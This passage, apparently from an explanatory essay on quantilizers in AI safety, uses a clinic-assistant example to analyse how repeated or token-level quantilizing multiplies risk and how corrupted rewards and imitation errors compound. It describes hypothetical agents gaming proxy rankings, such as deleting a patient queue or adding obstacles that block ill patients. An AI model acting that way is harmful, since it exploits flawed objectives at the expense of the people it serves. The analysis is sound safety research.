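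He also doubts that quantilizing is worth the computation. Taking the best of 1/q draws provides only log(1/q) of selection, and he expects that a bigger model with more training would usually be a better use of the same resources. Overall, he concludes that quantilizers don't make generative models much more useful for alignment.

A commenter replies that this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models when the training distribution really is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The commenter considers the statistical tradeoff between safety and filtering fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution was never safe.

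The clinic example supports both sides. With the faulty model and q = 0.2, the assistant has an expected hidden cost of 510, compared with 100,000 for a maximizer that deletes the queue every time. But designers who have that model could have the assistant imitate it instead, for an expected hidden cost of 102. Compared with imitation, quantilizing gains about 15 points of U and adds 408 to the expected hidden cost.

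## Choosing once and choosing many times

The limit on expected harm covers a single draw, but an assistant that runs a clinic for a year makes hundreds of choices. The protection q provides therefore depends on what the designers treat as one action. An action could be a single step, such as this Monday's decision about phone hours, or a plan that lists the steps for the next ten weeks. It could also be a policy, which specifies what to do in every situation that might arise, so that the assistant can react to events.

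### Ten ordinary choices

Every Monday for ten weeks, the clinic's assistant decides how patients can get in touch. One option each week adds an obstacle, such as shorter phone hours, a longer form or a stricter identity check. The manager adds the obstacle 10% of the time, independently each week. Adding the obstacle always ranks first, because it makes some patients give up and leave the list. One or two obstacles are a nuisance, but with all ten in place, seriously ill people can't reach the clinic.

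The manager would add all ten with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the assistant quantilizes each week's choice at q = 0.1, adding the obstacle makes up the whole top tenth every Monday, so the assistant adds all ten with certainty. If it quantilizes ten-week plans at q = 0.1, the disastrous plan becomes at most ten times as likely as for the manager, or one in a billion.

The weekly assistant always stays within its cap, since each choice is exactly ten times as likely as it was for her. But the probability ratios multiply, so over T steps the cap on a whole sequence is (1/q)ᵀ, which here is ten billion. To keep the sequence cap at 10, the designers would have to raise the weekly q to about 0.79. For a hundred steps they would need about 0.98, which is barely different from imitation.

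Quantilizing plans helps here only because the manager so rarely follows the bad plan. Suppose that after adding one obstacle, she adds each later one 90% of the time. She then adds all ten 3.9% of the time, and the assistant that ranks whole plans could add all ten 39% of the time.

### When the harms simply add up

Choosing step by step is much safer if each choice does separate harm and doesn't affect later situations. The expected total harm is then the sum of the expected harms at each step, and the single-choice limit applies to each step. If the manager's expected hidden harm is k at every step, the assistant's expected total over T steps is at most Tk/q, which is still 1/q times the manager's total.

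In fact, quantilizing whole plans can be worse in this case. Suppose the clinic faces its original decision ten times, with no connection between the decisions:

| Who decides | Expected total U | Expected total hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 160 | 20 |
| Quantilizer, each decision separately, q = 0.2 | 310 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, all ten together, q = 0.2 | about 220 | about 90 |

The limit on hidden cost is 100 for both quantilizers, but the one that ranks all ten decisions together gains much less U. The manager very rarely does well in all ten decisions, so the top fifth of her runs still contains many mediocre choices. With 1,000 decisions, ranking them together would raise the average U per decision only to about 16.5, compared with 16 for the manager and 31 for quantilizing each decision separately.

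MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games." Taylor also considered a series of independent games in which utility and cost add up. In the clinic, if the ten decisions are unrelated, the designers can safely quantilize them separately and get most of the benefit. But if the harm might depend on how the decisions combine, the cap for separate decisions at q = 0.2 is 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

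### Policies and the time spent in each state

Most real tasks fall between these cases, because each choice affects what happens next but not everything depends on everything else. A common model for such tasks is the finite Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite number of states and actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward. For the clinic, a state might consist of the length of the list and the current phone hours.

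Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) extends quantilizing to this setting. The designers have a reference policy, such as the manager's. Each state may have an unknown, nonnegative penalty, and the designers know only that the average penalty under that policy is at most k. A "quantilal" policy has the highest average of reward minus penalty that can be guaranteed under this limit. All these averages give less weight to later times.

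An adversary would put the whole penalty on the state whose share of the time has grown most compared with the manager's. If M is the largest such ratio, the guarantee is:

average reward − kM

This is the earlier formula, expected U − k/q, with shares of time in place of probabilities of actions. For example, if the manager keeps the phone line closed 2% of the time, a policy raises this to 6%, and no other state's share grows by a larger factor, then M is 3. With an average reward of 30 and k = 2, the policy's guaranteed value is 30 − 2 × 3 = 24.

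The assistant can't freely choose what share of its time to spend in each state taking each action, since it may have to pass through some states to reach others. It therefore can't simply "keep the top fraction." Kosoy instead finds the policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints that involve only sums of multiples of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the shares. They must add up to 1, be consistent with how the states lead to one another, and be zero for any state the manager never visits. The program maximizes the guaranteed value under these constraints, and the resulting shares determine the probability of each action in each state.

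Some facts about maximizing in an MDP carry over to quantilizing. There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time, or on the state alone if rewards are discounted by a fixed fraction at each step. A computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Unlike a maximizing policy, a quantilal policy may have to choose actions at random.

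For the ten obstacles, the guarantee depends on what the designers include in the state. If the state records which obstacles are in place, the manager almost never reaches the state with all ten, and any policy that spends much time there has a terrible guarantee. If the state records only this week's choice, no penalty can depend on the combination, so the guarantee doesn't account for the disaster. But recording ten obstacles requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and recording a hundred requires about 10³⁰, so a polynomial-time algorithm is little help. The algorithm also requires data on how the states lead to one another and how often the manager visits each one.

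### Many routes to the same bad state

An agent can also draw a policy at random once and then stick to it. If it draws from human policies, each policy becomes at most 1/q times as likely, and so does every course of events that could follow. This is difficult because records of the manager show only what she did, not what she would have done if the weeks had gone differently.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* explains why drawing evenly from the high-scoring policies is no substitute. If a state has a falsely high reward and can be reached in many ways, most of the high-scoring policies may be different routes to it. Weighting policies by human probability would help, as it did with the 1,000 versions of striking patients off.

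The paper's simple agent avoids the problem by staying in one state, drawn from those that display at least a threshold reward. In an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles, one tile displayed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, while one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs, compared with Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions earn the most:

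| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, the results are close to the 0.72 that an even draw among five tiles would give. With one goal tile, they fall below the expected 0.45, and the threshold of 0.8 that the paper's formula gives does worst. The formula assumes that high rewards are common, but nearly every tile in the grid is worth 0.1.

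The results varied a lot between runs, since an agent that drew the bad tile tended to stay on it. Drawing again every day would reduce this variation but would be worse if a single visit did permanent damage. With five tiles to choose from, an agent that drew once would have a 20% chance of visiting the bad one, while an agent that drew daily for ten days would have an 89% chance of visiting it at least once.

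For tasks where no single state keeps giving reward, the paper proposes a more general agent. It looks for policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, then favors those that draw on larger sets, because one false reward affects them less. The guarantee gets much weaker if the agent has to travel between rewards. If it gets no reward half the time, its average reward can't exceed 0.5 even when every reward is genuine. The paper describes this agent as unsuitable for practical use.

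### Ranking tokens and ranking answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so its designers could rank either the possible next tokens or complete answers. Ranking tokens steers the text early and avoids generating many answers and discarding most of them. But it makes every token a separate step, and the ratios by which each step can raise an option's probability multiply over the whole answer.

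The faulty model of the manager begins 5% of its plans with "delete" and gives "queue" a 2% chance of following "delete the," so the whole plan has a probability of 0.001. If the designers rank complete plans with q = 0.05, the assistant deletes the queue at most 2% of the time. If they rank tokens with the same q and these words always score highest, "delete" becomes certain and the chance of "queue" rises to 40%, so the assistant deletes the queue in 40% of its plans.

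To keep the cap at 5 for a 100-token answer, the designers would need a q of about 0.984 per token, which discards only the least promising 1.6% of the probability each time. Ordinary text rarely reaches the full (1/q)ᵀ because many tokens are already nearly certain, and a token with a probability of 0.99 can hardly become more likely. The multiplication matters most at the few points where the text could go in very different directions, which are also where a bad plan is likely to begin.

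Ranking complete answers doesn't solve the problem for a system that gives many answers, because each reply in a conversation is again one step. Seven quantilized replies with q = 0.2 have a combined cap of 5⁷, or 78,125, which allows more freedom than the silent teacher had with 10 nats. The same problem arises when an assistant carries out a long task through hundreds of separate commands, though its designers may have thought of each command as a small, well-protected choice.

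Designers could instead set a cap for the whole task and decide which choices should use it. Imitation has a ratio of 1 and uses none of the cap, so a total cap of 25 would allow two choices at q = 0.2 and imitation everywhere else. This seems sensible if a few decisions account for most of the benefit and somebody can identify them in advance.

### Contexts the agent creates for itself

Repeated selection also changes the situations in which the assistant has to predict the manager's actions. By the eighth week, the assistant that ranks each week's choice is running a clinic with seven obstacles in place. The manager would reach that state one time in ten million, so there is almost certainly no record of what she would do next. The learned model still assigns probabilities to her actions, but these are guesses based on quite different clinics.

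The error needn't be large in the situations the manager usually meets. Suppose the model is accurate except in contexts that arise in one in 10,000 of her plans. With q = 0.2, ranking complete plans would produce those contexts in at most one plan in 2,000. Ranking each step could make them certain after six steps, because each step can multiply their probability by up to 5, and 5⁶ is more than 10,000. Testing the model on ordinary weeks would not reveal the problem.

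Even a perfect prediction of what the manager would do can be a poor guide here, as it was when she feared an inspection. If the waiting room were full of furious patients, she might strike people off far more often than usual. The assistant's expected harm would still be at most 1/q times hers *in that context*, but she would hardly ever have let that situation develop.

### How imitation errors grow with the length of a task

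Behavior cloning trains a model to predict an expert's choices from records of them. Cao and Xie (2026) point out in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that standard next-token training of language models can be viewed this way. (The "quantization" in their title means rounding continuous actions into a limited set and is unrelated to quantilizers.) They note that small deviations can lead the learner into states the training data rarely covers, where it may make further mistakes.

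In the classic analysis, the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If a cloned model errs once in 10,000 steps, about 1% of its 100-step tasks go wrong, and each could lose up to 100 steps' worth of reward. In 1,000-step tasks, about 10% go wrong and each could lose up to 1,000 steps' worth, so making the task ten times as long can make the average loss a hundred times as large.

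*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this is often too pessimistic. It studies models trained with the log loss and assumes that one of the candidate models describes the expert exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and one rule covers every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the total reward is also capped regardless of length, the number needn't grow at all. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled in this way, longer tasks were no harder to imitate. The experts were trained AI agents rather than people.

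A quantilizer can't rely on the most favorable of these results, because it needs an expert whose behavior varies. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when each step earns its own reward, so a task ten times as long may need a hundred times as many demonstrations. They also find that proportional growth is possible when, roughly, mistakes are recoverable. A week of short phone hours is probably a recoverable mistake, unlike deleting the queue.

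The same theory gives a rough idea of how much data an accurate model of whole plans might take. The total variation distance ε between the expert's full sequences and the model's shrinks roughly like √(log N/n), where N is the number of candidate models and n is the number of recorded sequences. The clinic needed an ε of about 1 in 50,000. Guaranteeing that with a million candidates would take about 35 billion recorded plans, ignoring constants. Learning from an expert who never varied would take only about 700,000, but the quantilizer would then have nothing to choose from. These are worst-case rates, and a real model may learn much faster, though designers would have trouble proving that it had.

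One remedy is online imitation learning, in which the learner acts and the expert says what she would have done in each state it reaches. The manager could look at the clinic with seven obstacles and answer that she would reopen the phone line. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this can't improve on behavior cloning with the log loss. But their result concerns a learner that tries to imitate the expert, and so mostly meets the situations she meets. When a quantilizer ranks actions at every step, the ranking pushes it away from those situations, so her answers could help much more, if she has the time to give them and knows what she would do.
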